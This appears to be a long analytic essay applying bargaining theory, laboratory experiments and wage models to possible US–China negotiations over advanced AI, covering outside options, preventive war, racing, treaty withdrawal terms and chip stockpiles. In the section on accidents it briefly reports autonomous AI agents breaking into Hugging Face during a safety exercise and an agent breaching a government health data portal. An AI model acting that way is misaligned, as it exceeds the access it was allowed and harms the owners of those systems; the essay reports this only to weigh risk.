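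The union is willing to strike because, if it failed to strike when expected, the firm would conclude that it never would, and the wage would fall back to 40. Losing a day's pay is worth it to keep 70. Every wage between 40 and 70 can likewise be an equilibrium, because the parties can treat a deviation as the signal to switch to the outcome that is worst for whoever deviated. Some equilibria include a strike that lasts for a while before both sides agree, although each has known everything about the other from the start.

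Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky showed in *Money Burning and Multiple Equilibria in Bargaining* (1994) that the same thing can happen whenever a party can destroy value between offers. Suppose A proposes first, δ is 0.9, and A can destroy a tenth of the remaining gain each time B refuses an offer. If A never does this, it gets the usual 52.6. If B expects A to do it every time, each refusal leaves B less to bargain over, and A gets 70.1. Destroying value also reduces what A can get, but A would lose more by giving up the threat. After a refusal, carrying out the threat is worth 51.1 to A, while returning to the ordinary game is worth 42.6. Any share for A between 52.6 and 70.1 is possible.

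Branislav Slantchev applied this to war in *The Power to Hurt* (2003). In his model, fighting harms both states and benefits neither, and the states know everything about each other. They may still fight, because a state that stopped would get a much worse settlement than the one it is fighting for. The outcome depends on how much harm each state can do to the other and how much it can bear.

The same logic applies to the two blocs. Suppose again that permanent sanctions would reduce B's payoff by 10 units and A's by 4. A's share can reach 55 if A imposes sanctions only in rounds where B has refused an offer, and it is 50 if A never imposes them. At a 5 per cent discount rate, one month of sanctions reduces A's payoff by less than 0.02 units, so A would rather accept that loss than lose its reputation for imposing sanctions and the 5 units that depend on it. If B can impose the same kind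 of sanctions on A, any share for A between 45 and 55 is an equilibrium.

The outside option principle compares an option with the default share, but when sanctions are possible, the default share depends on whether the parties expect them to be used. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and B can leave for 47 after refusing an offer. If neither side used sanctions, B would get 50 and the option would be irrelevant. If B expects A to use them, B would have to settle for 45 without the option, so A must offer at least 47 and can keep at most 53. An option worth less than the even split can therefore still limit how much A gains from sanctions.

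## Evidence from experiments and wages

Experimenters can test the outside option principle by letting one bargainer leave with a fixed sum and varying that sum. The principle predicts that a weak option won't change the deal, whereas the split-the-difference rule predicts that any option helps its holder.

### Experiments with a right to leave

The outside option principle fit the results of the 1989 experiment by Binmore and colleagues better than the split-the-difference rule did, but players who were only trying to be fair could have produced the same results. When both sides are equally patient and the outside option is weak, the principle predicts a nearly even split, which most people would call fair. If one side can leave with £6 when the deal is worth £10, the principle predicts that it gets £6, and a partner who wants the most equal deal the other side will accept would also offer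 £6. To separate strategy from fairness, an experiment needs a default share far from half.

Binmore, Proulx and colleagues (1998) studied a different question, whether hard bargaining makes people lose deals that would have benefited both. In their game, set out in the working paper *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities* (1995), the players move once, at the same time, instead of exchanging offers. The first player claims a share of a sum, and the second either makes a claim or opts out. If the second player opts out, she gets a fixed payment and the first player gets nothing. If both make claims that total no more than the sum, each gets their claim plus half of whatever is left over. If the claims total more than the sum, both get nothing.

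Suppose two players are dividing £10 and the second can opt out for £6. A deal would give the pair £4 more than her leaving. But if she expects the first player to claim £5, she can get at most £5 by staying, so she leaves and the £4 is lost. The subjects often failed to reach the efficient outcome, and conflict became more common when the option was high but still smaller than the sum. In the alternating-offers game, the first player would have avoided this by matching the option after she refused. A strong option therefore carries a risk that the theorem leaves out. It shrinks the gain from a deal, so a small misjudgement is enough to lose all of it.

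### Patience and fairness

*Gaming with Fairness*, by Zwick and Mak, surveys experiments in which theory predicts a default share far from half. In a 1990 experiment by Weg and colleagues, pairs divided 60 Israeli shekels, and the sum lost value for each player with every refusal. When the first proposer kept 90 per cent of the value from one round to the next and the other player kept 50 per cent, the theory predicted that the first proposer would get 91 per cent of the sum. The prediction was 18 per cent when these discount factors were reversed, and 60 per cent when both players kept 67 per cent. The average final offers were in the opposite order to these predictions, and a model in which both players receive equal amounts fitted the data much better than the theory did. Zwick and colleagues got similar results in 1992 when they replaced the shrinking sum with a chance of breakdown.

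In theory, a bloc's patience sets the threshold that an outside option must exceed to raise its share. An option worth 45 units should help an impatient bloc that expects only 40, but if people settle near 50 whatever their patience, the option won't help it.

Rapoport and colleagues, also in 1990, had subjects divide 30 shekels. Each refusal cost a player a fixed amount, for example 0.10 shekels for one and 2.50 for the other. In theory, the player with the lower cost takes all or nearly all of the money. With experience, lower-cost players generally did.

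Zwick and Mak explain the difference by what the weaker player can do about an unequal offer. When the sum shrinks, he can keep refusing until both players' shares are close to nothing, and then they are equal. When refusals have fixed costs, each refusal puts him another 2.40 shekels behind, so he can't reduce the inequality by refusing.

In the 1980s, Werner Güth and colleagues concluded from simpler games that the theory loses its predictive power when its results are socially unacceptable. Binmore and his colleagues thought that people start with an even split because it is an obvious compromise, and give it up once they understand the game. In a 2007 experiment on the same question, they had subjects play against robots first. The robots steered some groups towards equal payoffs and others towards different outcomes. When the subjects later played each other, they began with what they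 had learned from the robots but gradually moved to an equilibrium of the game. Zwick and Mak call the debate a draw. In their reading, most settlements lie between the theoretical prediction and an even split, and how close they come to the prediction depends on how well the weaker side can resist. Rubinstein has said that he never thought his model was meant to predict behaviour.

Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied discount factors, outside options, the chance of termination and who moved first within one design. The results largely contradicted the theory's predictions, and the outcomes were often inefficient. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between two situations when the theory predicted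 a larger difference. The theory was therefore of some use for predicting which way a change would move the terms, but not the terms themselves.

### An option worth nothing that changed the deal

The clearest evidence that a weak outside option can matter comes from an experiment published by Weg and Zwick in 1994 and described in Zwick and Mak's survey. Pairs divided $20, and each round cost one player $2.00 and the other $0.10. Half of the pairs could only accept or make a counteroffer. In the other half, a player could also quit, which left both with nothing and still liable for the costs they had run up. Nobody should want to quit for nothing, so the theory predicts the same deals in both groups. The next table gives the results from each subject's third time as first mover.

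| | No right to quit | Right to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Opening demand that a quarter of low-cost players reached or exceeded, when they moved first | $18 | $14 |
| Games in which the low-cost player got at least 80 per cent, when that player moved first | 59 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Games in which the low-cost player got at least 80 per cent, when the other player moved first | 28 per cent | 11 per cent |

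The high-cost player quit in only 4 of 108 games, so the low-cost players had hardly ever experienced a walkout. They still asked for less because one was possible.

The survey's explanation is again about fairness. A player who must either accept $2 out of $20 or pay another $2 to continue cannot end up even with the other player. If he can quit, he gives up the $2 but the other player loses $18, and they end up equal apart from their costs. Some people will give up the $2 to do this, so the threat to quit is empty only if the player cares about nothing but his own money. A low-cost player who suspects that the other might quit leaves him more.

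How far people go to avoid an unfair deal depends on what it costs. Zwick and Chen tested this in 1999 by having players bargain over HK$50. A refusal cost the stronger player between HK$0.50 and HK$5 and the weaker player between HK$10 and HK$14.50. Under the theory, the stronger player should get at least 90 per cent in every case. Some weaker players turned down an offer and then proposed terms that would leave them with less, which makes sense only as resistance. They did this more often when it cost the other side more, and less often when it cost them more. They did it less with experience because they learned to accept unequal deals, not because the stronger players lowered their demands.

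Zwick and Mak argue that people think it fair for bargainers to use advantages they bring to the table, such as patience or an outside option, but resist the use of advantages the rules provide, such as the right to make the last offer. Similarly, people accept that one basketball team has taller players but would object to a sloping court. On this account, a binding outside option is among the easiest advantages to exploit.

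*Opting out* reports a laboratory test of the two exit rules, the bazaar and the high-tech market. The results confirmed the theory's predictions only after the analysis allowed for a significant fraction of subjects who disliked inequality.

In the quitting experiment, the worthless option moved a very unequal deal towards an even one. Fairness gives no reason to expect such an option to make an even deal unequal. This fits Morita and Servátka's finding that the premium buyers paid shrank as the option's value rose. A weak option may therefore help a bloc that would otherwise get 20 units out of 100, but do little for one that already expects 50.

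### Wages and the cost of delay

The standard labour-market model, which Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides published in 1994, assumes that the prospect of unemployment affects what a worker can get from an employer. The worker and the employer split the value of the job beyond what they would get without a deal. For the worker, that no-deal payoff is the value of going back to look for another job.

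In the standard version of the model, when output per worker falls everywhere in a recession, other jobs pay less too, so the worker's alternative gets worse and the wage falls by 93 per cent of the fall in output. Employers' profits from a new worker hardly change, so they keep recruiting and unemployment barely rises. In real recessions, unemployment rises a good deal more.

Hall and Milgrom (2007), in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*, argue that the model is wrong to treat ending the talks as the threat. The worker and the employer spent time and money finding each other, and both would lose by starting again, so neither can credibly threaten to leave over a somewhat disappointing offer. They can credibly threaten to hold out for better terms, so the wage depends on what a delay costs each side.

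They put this into an alternating-offers game. In each period without agreement, the worker receives z, the value of her time while not working, and the employer loses γ, the cost of preparing another offer. In the simplest case, the job would last for ever and can't disappear during the talks. Converted to a daily wage, their formula is then

w = ½(p + z + γ),

where p is the value of a day's work. This is the rule for interim payoffs, with the employer's interim payoff equal to −γ. If p is $200, z is $80 and γ is $40, the wage is $160. An extra dollar of delay cost for the employer adds 50 cents to the wage, and the value of going back to unemployment does not appear at all.

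If output falls to $180 and the costs of waiting stay the same, the wage falls by $10 to $150, and the employer's profit from the worker falls from $40 to $30. In the standard model, the wage would absorb 93 per cent of the fall in output, so it would fall by $18.60 and the profit by only $1.40. Employers recruit for the profit, so they cut back hiring much more in the first case, and unemployment rises further.

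The full model also includes a chance that the job disappears while the worker and employer are bargaining. The worker would then be unemployed involuntarily, so the value of unemployment enters the model as a breakdown payoff, but Hall and Milgrom expect its influence to be secondary. If the job were certain to disappear after any refusal, the threats would be the same as in the standard model.

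Their example is bargaining between General Motors and the United Auto Workers. The union saves a strike fund and the company stockpiles cars so that each can hold out longer. The workers never seriously consider resigning for good, and the company does not consider replacing them all. A law that made it more expensive for General Motors to dismiss its workforce during a strike should therefore have no effect on wages.

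The case for the model is indirect. In the published version, Hall and Milgrom report that reasonable parameter values give larger swings in employment than the standard model does. But they offer no direct evidence on how flexible wages are, and their result depends on other quantities, such as the cost of recruiting. A higher recruiting cost makes unemployment less sensitive to output. Hagedorn and Manovskii also get realistic swings with the standard bargain by assuming that workers are almost indifferent between working and searching. Hall and Milgrom reply that this would require people to adjust how much they work far more than labour supply research has found.

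### Unemployment benefits in Austria

A direct test needs something that changes the value of being out of work without changing the value of the job. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, 2020) uses four large reforms of unemployment benefits in Austria to measure how wages changed for people who already had a job when the reforms improved their alternative to it.

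For each extra dollar of unemployment benefits, wages rose by less than one cent, and Jäger and colleagues could reject any response above three cents. The split-the-difference approach predicts between 24 and 48 cents. They also found no response among people with low wages, people likely to be unemployed for a long time, or people hired out of unemployment by a new employer.

The outside option principle would explain this if unemployment is worse than the job for nearly everyone. A worker whose outside option binds should receive the full value of any improvement in it. If benefits were a binding option for one worker in twenty, a one-dollar rise in benefits would raise wages by five cents on average, which the data rule out. The share of workers for whom benefits bind would have to be below about 3 per cent.

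The results for people hired out of unemployment are harder to reconcile with Hall and Milgrom's model. An employed worker earns a wage while she bargains with her employer, so benefits are not part of her interim payoff. But if an unemployed applicant keeps receiving benefits while she negotiates, higher benefits should raise her wage. Perhaps she can't hold out for a better wage while living on benefits, or perhaps there was little bargaining. Wages would also not respond to benefits if employers set pay by a fixed scale without negotiating. Hall and Milgrom doubt that most employers make take-it-or-leave-it offers, but they say that essentially nobody has studied the question. The Austrian results are therefore strong evidence against splitting the difference with unemployment as the no-deal payoff, but only weak evidence for any particular replacement.

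### Outside offers that change pay

Everyday experience seems to contradict this, because workers do get raises by showing their employer a better offer. Firms can use their outside options too. *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* cites two cases that Carpenter and Rudisill documented in 2003. Volvo Trucks North America used the option of moving from Virginia to Mexico to make the auto workers' union accept much lower wages. Halliburton had the option of moving from Maryland to Mexico, and it moved after the other side rejected its offers.

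The principle is consistent with both the raises and the Austrian result, because a rival employer's offer can be better than the present job, while unemployment rarely is. Suppose a worker produces $40 an hour and her default wage is $30. Raising what she would get if unemployed from $12 to $14 leaves her wage at $30, and so does a $28 offer from another firm. A $33 offer raises her wage to $33. Volvo's case fits if the company would have earned more by moving than by staying at the old wages. Halliburton's is harder to explain, since under the theorem nobody leaves as long as a deal exists that is better for both sides. Either no such deal existed, or the other side misjudged how good the company's alternative was.

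A rise in pay after an outside offer is not enough to test the principle, since the split-the-difference rule predicts that too. The two differ over weak offers. It would be evidence against the principle if a $28 offer regularly raised a $30 wage, or if a $33 offer regularly raised it to $36.50, as splitting the difference predicts. It would also be evidence against the principle if strike pay or company inventories had no effect on wages. Pay records are not well suited to testing the effect of weak offers, because a worker has little reason to show her employer an offer that is worse than her present job. An offer may also convince the employer that the worker is more productive than it thought, and then her pay can rise above the offer without any change in bargaining power.

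### Governments and large firms

All of this evidence comes from settings that differ from a negotiation between two blocs, and the differences don't all push the results in the same direction. Laboratory subjects divide small sums and often play the same game several times. Experience moved them from even splits towards the theoretical prediction, but governments bargaining over advanced AI for the first time will have no such experience. According to Zwick and Mak, newcomers rely on whatever norm the situation suggests, so a first agreement might be closer to an even split than the blocs' real positions justify.

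The effect of higher stakes is less clear. Zwick and Chen's subjects put up with unfairness when resisting it was expensive, and refusing a poor share of a very large gain would be very expensive. But they also resisted more when it hurt the other side more, and a refusal here would hurt the other side a lot. The people who decide are also officials or managers, who answer to others for the result. If they leave the bargaining to AI systems, fairness may matter less. In the experiment where language models played a customer and a supplier, the supplier followed the theory much more closely than people had.

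The size of the outside option is also much easier to determine in these studies than it is for rival blocs. An experimenter tells the players what they get by leaving, and Austrian law sets the level of benefits. A bloc has to estimate what its rival could achieve alone, and the rival has reasons to exaggerate. The General Motors example is closer to the case of blocs, since both sides are large organizations that have faced each other many times, but even there each side knows roughly how long the other can last.

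Finally, an experimenter pays out what the players agreed, and a court can enforce a wage contract, but a treaty between blocs may have no such enforcement. An outside option that was too weak to matter when the blocs signed can then change the terms a few years later if it has grown stronger.

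## Deploying AI alone and the use of force against it

A bloc that can develop and deploy powerful AI without an agreement has an outside option, but the chance of failure reduces the option's value. Suppose bloc A, deploying alone, has a 60 per cent chance of getting 90 of the 100 units and spends 10 units whether or not it succeeds. On average, A would get 0.6 × 90 − 10 = 44 units. It can expect 50 from a deal, so bloc B has no reason to concede anything when A threatens to deploy alone.

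The threat is weaker than the prize of 90 suggests. At these costs, the option binds only if A's chance of success is above two in three. With an 80 per cent chance, the option is worth 62, and B has to match it.

### Accidents, countermeasures and lost cooperation

A failed attempt may leave A worse off than not trying. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise, and that the Australian government said an OpenAI agent had breached its health data portal. A bloc that rushed a far more capable system into use would risk much more. If one attempt in ten ended in an accident in which A lost 50 units on top of what it had spent, the value of its outside option would fall from 44 to 39.

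Rivals also respond. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race to deploy a dangerous military technology. Each state trades safety against speed, and a disaster would affect all of them. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning.

If A leaves the talks, B has reason to speed up, and A may then cut its own safety work to stay ahead. Suppose A's chance of success is 75 per cent if B keeps its current pace, but 60 per cent if B races. A planner in A who ignores B's response will value leaving at 57.5 and expect B to match that. B knows that it would race, so it values A's option at 44 and offers nothing extra. If A acts on its own estimate, it gives up a deal worth 50 for an option worth 44.

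If A leaves, it may also lose cooperation on other matters. The US and Chinese governments have proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each other, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If a walkout over AI ended such arrangements, and they were worth 15 units to A, even the option worth 62 would fall to 47 and stop binding.

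### Income while the talks continue

A avoids most of these losses if it can deploy its systems and keep negotiating. Suppose deployment earns A 2 units a year until a deal replaces that income, and both blocs discount at 5 per cent. This interim payoff is worth 40 units, so it raises A's share from 50 to 70.

Deploying AI during the talks can add a risk of an accident that ends them. If that risk is 5 per cent a year and neither bloc gets anything afterwards, the value of A's income in the reference point falls from 40 to 20, and its share falls from 70 to 60. If A would also lose 20 units in the accident, its share falls to 55. If each bloc would lose 20 units, A's share is 60 again, because the added loss gives both blocs the same extra reason to settle quickly. A risk that A creates for both blocs therefore weakens its bargaining position less than a risk that A alone would bear.

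Companies currently seem more eager and able than governments to develop powerful AI. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that rivals may still see a company's systems as the state's. For example, Chinese military researchers linked the Go-playing system AlphaGo to American state power, although a private firm had built it. A commercial release can therefore alarm the other bloc even if the government earns little from it and gains no bargaining power.

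### Dominance as an alternative to a deal

A's option would be worth nearly 100 if deploying alone could give it lasting control over everyone else. Patell and Guest call this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that a state can get the outcomes it prefers in every field of power and keep that position indefinitely. They cite writers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dan Hendrycks, who claim that sole possession of powerful AI might upset nuclear deterrence and bring such an advantage, as well as several analysts who doubt it. The leading state would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once.

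Even a small risk of retaliation matters a lot because the possible damage is far larger than the prize. Suppose A has a 95 per cent chance of taking all 100 units and a 5 per cent chance of provoking a nuclear attack in which it loses 1,000. The attempt has an expected value of 95 − 50, or 45, which is less than the 50 A would get from an even split.

In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler similarly argued that if advanced AI multiplied resources a thousandfold, cooperating would be a safer way to become much better off than fighting over them. The argument is strongest if extra resources matter less to those who already have plenty. Suppose a bloc's benefit rises with the logarithm of its resources, which start at 1. Having all of a thousandfold increase is then worth 6.9 and having half of it is worth 6.2, or 90 per cent as much. If a failed bid for dominance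 left the bloc where it started, the bloc would prefer the bid to an even split only if the chance of success were above about 90 per cent.

The opposing case is that states compete for security as well as wealth, and security depends on relative strength. Half of a much larger total does little to reassure a bloc that expects its rival to use the other half against it. Bessent reasoned this way in November 2026 when he said, AsiaOne reported, that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Drexler's argument is therefore more persuasive if each side can check that the other isn't preparing to dominate it.

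### When fighting beats the status quo

A bloc may also attack instead of making a deal. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) adds this move to Rubinstein's game. Two states bargain over a territory, and each already holds part of it. A state that receives an offer can accept it, make a counteroffer or end the bargaining by attacking. The winner takes the whole territory, and both states suffer losses from fighting. Both know how likely each is to win.

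The status quo pays both states while they talk, and together they already hold everything there is to divide. In the formula for interim payoffs, gA and gB then add up to the whole gain and nothing remains to split. A's default share is simply what it already holds. If A holds a share q, would win with probability p and would lose c by fighting, its threat counts only if

p − c > q.

Suppose A and B each hold 50 of 100 units, the winner of a war would take everything, and each side would lose 15 units by fighting, whatever the outcome. If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, fighting is worth 45 to A on average. B knows that A would rather keep its 50, so A's threat to fight is not credible and the division stays the same. If A's chance is 80 per cent, fighting is worth 65, so B offers exactly 65 and A accepts. B keeps 35, compared with an average of 5 from a war, and so gets all of the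 30 units that the two save by not fighting. The split-the-difference rule would give half of those 30 units to A, raising its share to 80.

At most one state can have a credible threat. B's threat is credible only if (1 − p) − cB > 1 − q. Adding this to A's condition gives −cA − cB > 0, which is impossible when cA and cB are positive.

Whether a state gains by threatening to fight depends on the difference between its strength and what it already holds. A state with an 80 per cent chance of winning gains nothing from the threat if it holds 70, since fighting is worth 65. A state with a 40 per cent chance can demand more if it holds 10, since fighting is worth 25. So a weak bloc that has little to lose may be the one whose outside option binds.

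As long as each state knows the other's costs, they never fight, because the satisfied state always offers just enough to prevent it. Powell then made each state unsure of the other's cost of fighting, which he also interprets as its resolve. The next table assumes that A holds 50. In the last column, each state thinks the other's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units.

| A's chance of winning | A's payoff from fighting at a cost of 15 | A's share if B knows that cost | Chance of war if neither knows the other's cost |
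|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 35 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 per cent | 45 | 50 | 9 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 55 | 55 | 16 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 65 | 65 | 21 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 75 | 75 | 24 per cent |

War becomes possible because B doesn't know A's cost of fighting and has to guess what offer A will accept. Suppose A's chance of winning is 80 per cent and B's own cost of war is 15. If B offers nothing beyond the status quo, A attacks if its cost is below 30, so B faces a 30 per cent risk of war. Raising the offer by one unit would cost B that unit in the 70 per cent of cases where A would have accepted anyway. It would prevent a war in 1 per cent of cases, and each war avoided saves B 45 units. The expected saving of 0.45 is smaller than the expected cost of 0.7, so B offers nothing more and accepts the risk of war.

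In this equilibrium, a state that prefers war to the status quo either accepts an offer or attacks, and never makes a counteroffer. A state that rejects an offer and keeps bargaining therefore shows that it prefers the status quo to war, and the other side then ignores its threats.

Powell finds that war is least likely when the division of benefits matches the distribution of power, whether or not that distribution is even. This contradicts both the school of international relations that expects peace when power is evenly balanced and the school that expects it when one state is much stronger. If one bloc is much stronger, an equal division of the gains from AI could therefore be less stable than an unequal one.

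Unlike Powell's states, two blocs bargaining over AI would create something new by agreeing. If each bloc has 30 under the status quo and a deal would raise the total to 100, each can expect 50 from bargaining. The option to fight then improves a bloc's terms only if fighting is worth more than 50 to it, even though it now holds only 30.

### Striking before a rival gets ahead

Powell kept each side's chance of winning fixed. A lead in AI might change that chance quickly, and a bloc that expects to fall behind may want to fight while it still can.

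Suppose each bloc holds 50, each would win a war today with probability one half, and fighting costs each of them 15. Fighting is worth 35 to B, so B has no reason to start a war over the present terms. But both know that A will have powerful AI in a year and would then win with 95 per cent probability. Fighting would then be worth 80 to A, so A could demand 80 and leave B with 20. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, B gets 0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 20, or 21.5, by waiting, which is less than the 35 it can expect from attacking now.

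Even if A gave B everything for the coming year, B would get only 24. A would rather promise B 35 forever than fight, since the promise would leave A with 65 and a war would leave it with 35. But once A had powerful AI, nothing would make it keep the promise. James Fearon and Powell explain some wars by commitment problems of this kind, in which states fight although both are fully informed and would be better off with lasting terms.

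Patell and Guest apply the same idea to the United States and its rivals. They think a government might attack, even at the risk of nuclear war, if it feared the US would use a decisive advantage to threaten its country's survival. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

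A rival would feel sure of being overwhelmed only if it believed three things: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the US is on course to get one, and that the US would want to use it against the rival. Suppose the rival, B, thinks each of these is 70 per cent likely if the ones before it are true. B then puts the chance of losing everything at 34 per cent, so its 50 units are worth about 33 to it on average. It attacks because attacking is worth 35.

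A could prevent this by making B less afraid or by giving it more. If B thought any one of the three claims only 60 per cent likely, it would put its chance of losing everything at 29 per cent. Waiting would then be worth slightly more than 35, so B would hold back. Otherwise A would have to give B a little over 53 units. B's threat to strike can thus raise its share even though striking pays less than the 50 it already has, because B isn't sure it will keep the 50. If A's restraint were credible, A would keep the 3 extra units and avoid the risk of war.

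Restraint is hard to make credible, because a government that plans to overwhelm its rivals would also want to look harmless. Suppose A offers to spend money now as proof of its intentions. A restrained A gains 15 from peace, since it keeps 50 instead of the 35 it would get from war. An aggressive A that means to take all 100 gains 65. It would therefore match any payment a restrained A would make, and B would learn nothing from the offer.

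A deposit that A forfeits if it turns on B works better in principle, because it gives even an aggressive A a reason to hold back. The deposit would have to be worth more to A than the 50 units it could seize, but Patell and Guest warn that sums considered enormous today might seem trivial to a state with powerful AI. A government's intentions can also change after it gains that power or after other people take office.

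Patell and Guest also discuss building AI systems that lack the most threatening capabilities or refuse to use them against other states. Developers can't yet make systems refuse reliably, and a rival would have to verify that no secret systems existed. Patell and Guest think a combination of measures might be enough, especially since rivals may need reassurance only until they expect to catch up.

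### The threat to resume racing

A bloc that is behind can make the less drastic threat of racing. *The IAEA Solution*, a model of technology competition from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a pact that relies on this threat. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other technical discoveries.

A leader may share technology with its rival instead of paying it not to race, because the rival would expect the payments to stop once it had fallen further behind. Suppose A leads B in a race for 100 units, B has a 30 per cent chance of winning, and racing costs each side 10. Racing is then worth 60 to A and 20 to B, so B won't give it up for less than 20, and A is better off giving B that much than racing. But if A pays B a yearly sum, B's laboratories fall further behind while they sit out the race. Once B's chance has dropped to 10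 per cent, racing is worth nothing to it and A can stop paying. B can foresee this, so it refuses the money and races from the start. If A shares technology instead, B's chance stays near 30 per cent and racing remains worth about 20 to it, so A has to keep sharing to stop B from racing again.

The pact also works if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. But when the rewards of being first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A laggard with no hope of catching up has no threat to preserve. If the laggard is close behind, what the leader shares could presumably let it overtake.

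*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates talks on cooperation. China's threat to keep racing therefore probably gives it some bargaining power. But President Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead, and experts told VOA that they did not expect the two countries to discuss technological cooperation. The US government is instead trying to widen the gap, partly by restricting exports of advanced chips, which makes racing less valuable to China and so reduces what the US would have to concede in any later pact.

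### Exit terms in agreements to limit AI

The rules for leaving an agreement also affect what a threat to leave is worth. Finke considers an agreement between the NATO states and China to limit the computing power that developers may use to train an AI system. The limit would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two more years or end it. A state could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

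A notice period weakens the option of leaving by giving the other side time to respond. Suppose that A would have a 75 per cent chance of succeeding alone if it left without warning, because B would be slow to react. With notice, B can prepare for a race, and A's chance falls to 60 per cent. Using the earlier prize of 90 and cost of 10, leaving is worth 57.5 to A without warning and 44 after notice. The notice period therefore turns a binding outside option into one that no longer affects the bargain. The delay itself matters much less, since waiting four months reduces the option's value by under 2 per cent at an annual discount rate of 5 per cent.

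Finke chose a four-month notice period because of countries outside the agreement. A non-signatory might get enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and start building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so signatories need to be free of the agreement by then if they want to stay ahead. A short notice period protects members against outsiders, but it also gives them less time to respond to a partner that leaves and strengthens each member's threat to leave. Without such outsiders, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause at all.

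Among earlier treaties, the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons required six months' notice of withdrawal, its successor New START required three, and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships, required two years. Four months is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites.

Under many treaties, a departing state is also expected to name the extraordinary events that justify its decision. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members do not recognize the withdrawal. A disputed exit damages a state's reputation, which lowers the value of leaving, as lost trade does. Finke expects reputation to be the main thing keeping great powers in an AI agreement, unless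 the signatories could shut down one another's chips.

An expiry date changes the bargaining because, if the parties don't renew the limit, each bloc gets its payoff from an unrestricted race without having to walk out. Suppose the race would be worth 44 to A and 20 to B, and renewal would be worth 100 in total. If the limit continued until someone chose to leave, neither bloc could use its racing payoff as a threat, because each would get less than 50 by racing, and the split would stay at 50–50. If the limit lapses on a fixed date and each bloc has an equal chance of making the last offer, A can expect its 44 plus half of the remaining 36, or 62. So A would prefer a treaty that lapses and B would prefer one that continues by default, even if they agreed about everything else.

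### The US–China dialogue on AI

The US and China aren't yet bargaining over limits that either could threaten to abandon. Their planned dialogue on AI was part of an eight-point consensus from the September 2026 summit in Washington, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Shortly before mid-November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the US had established the dialogue with China. He said the aim was to protect both countries from the risks of AI and prevent misunderstandings, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

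Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the meeting included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

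A treaty restricting AI development looks a long way off. Trump opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, and McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. Finke reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

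The planned channel for reporting AI incidents could still affect later bargaining by making an accident less likely to end the talks. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other.

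If the channel cut the yearly chance of a collapse from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the bloc with a breakdown payoff of 20 in the earlier example would get 51.7 instead of 55. Both blocs would be safer, but the bloc that a collapse would hurt less would have a smaller bargaining advantage.

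## Compute stockpiles and control over chip supply

Deploying AI alone, racing a rival and selling AI services during the talks all take large numbers of advanced chips. A bloc can stockpile chips before the talks start, and it can try to stop the other bloc from getting them. Both steps mostly change how much each bloc loses while it waits for a deal, even though they look like preparations for doing without one.

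### Stockpiles and patience

In Muthoo's example, an employer with a large stock of coal can keep supplying its customers during a miners' strike. Each week of the strike therefore costs it less, and it can hold out for better terms even if it has no plan for managing without miners.

Suppose delay reduces the value of the gain by 10 per cent a year for both A and B, so they split it evenly. A then buys enough chips to keep its laboratories working at full speed until there is a deal, and its loss from delay falls to 5 per cent a year. By the formula for unequal discount rates, A's share rises from 50 to about 67 per cent, even though what A would get by leaving hasn't changed.

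Kohlscheen and O'Connell, in *A Sovereign Debt Model with Trade Credit and Reserves*, find the same effect for a government that owes money to foreign banks. During renegotiation, the banks cut off the short-term credit the country uses to pay for trade, which makes the country more eager to settle. A country with foreign-currency reserves can pay for trade without that credit.

Suppose the two sides are dividing 100 units, both discount at 5 per cent a year, and the loss of trade credit costs the country 2 units a year. Without reserves, the country gets 30. Reserves raise its share to 40 if they cover half of the loss and to 50 if they cover all of it. The country also keeps the reserves, because they earn 5 per cent interest and so lose no value while it waits.

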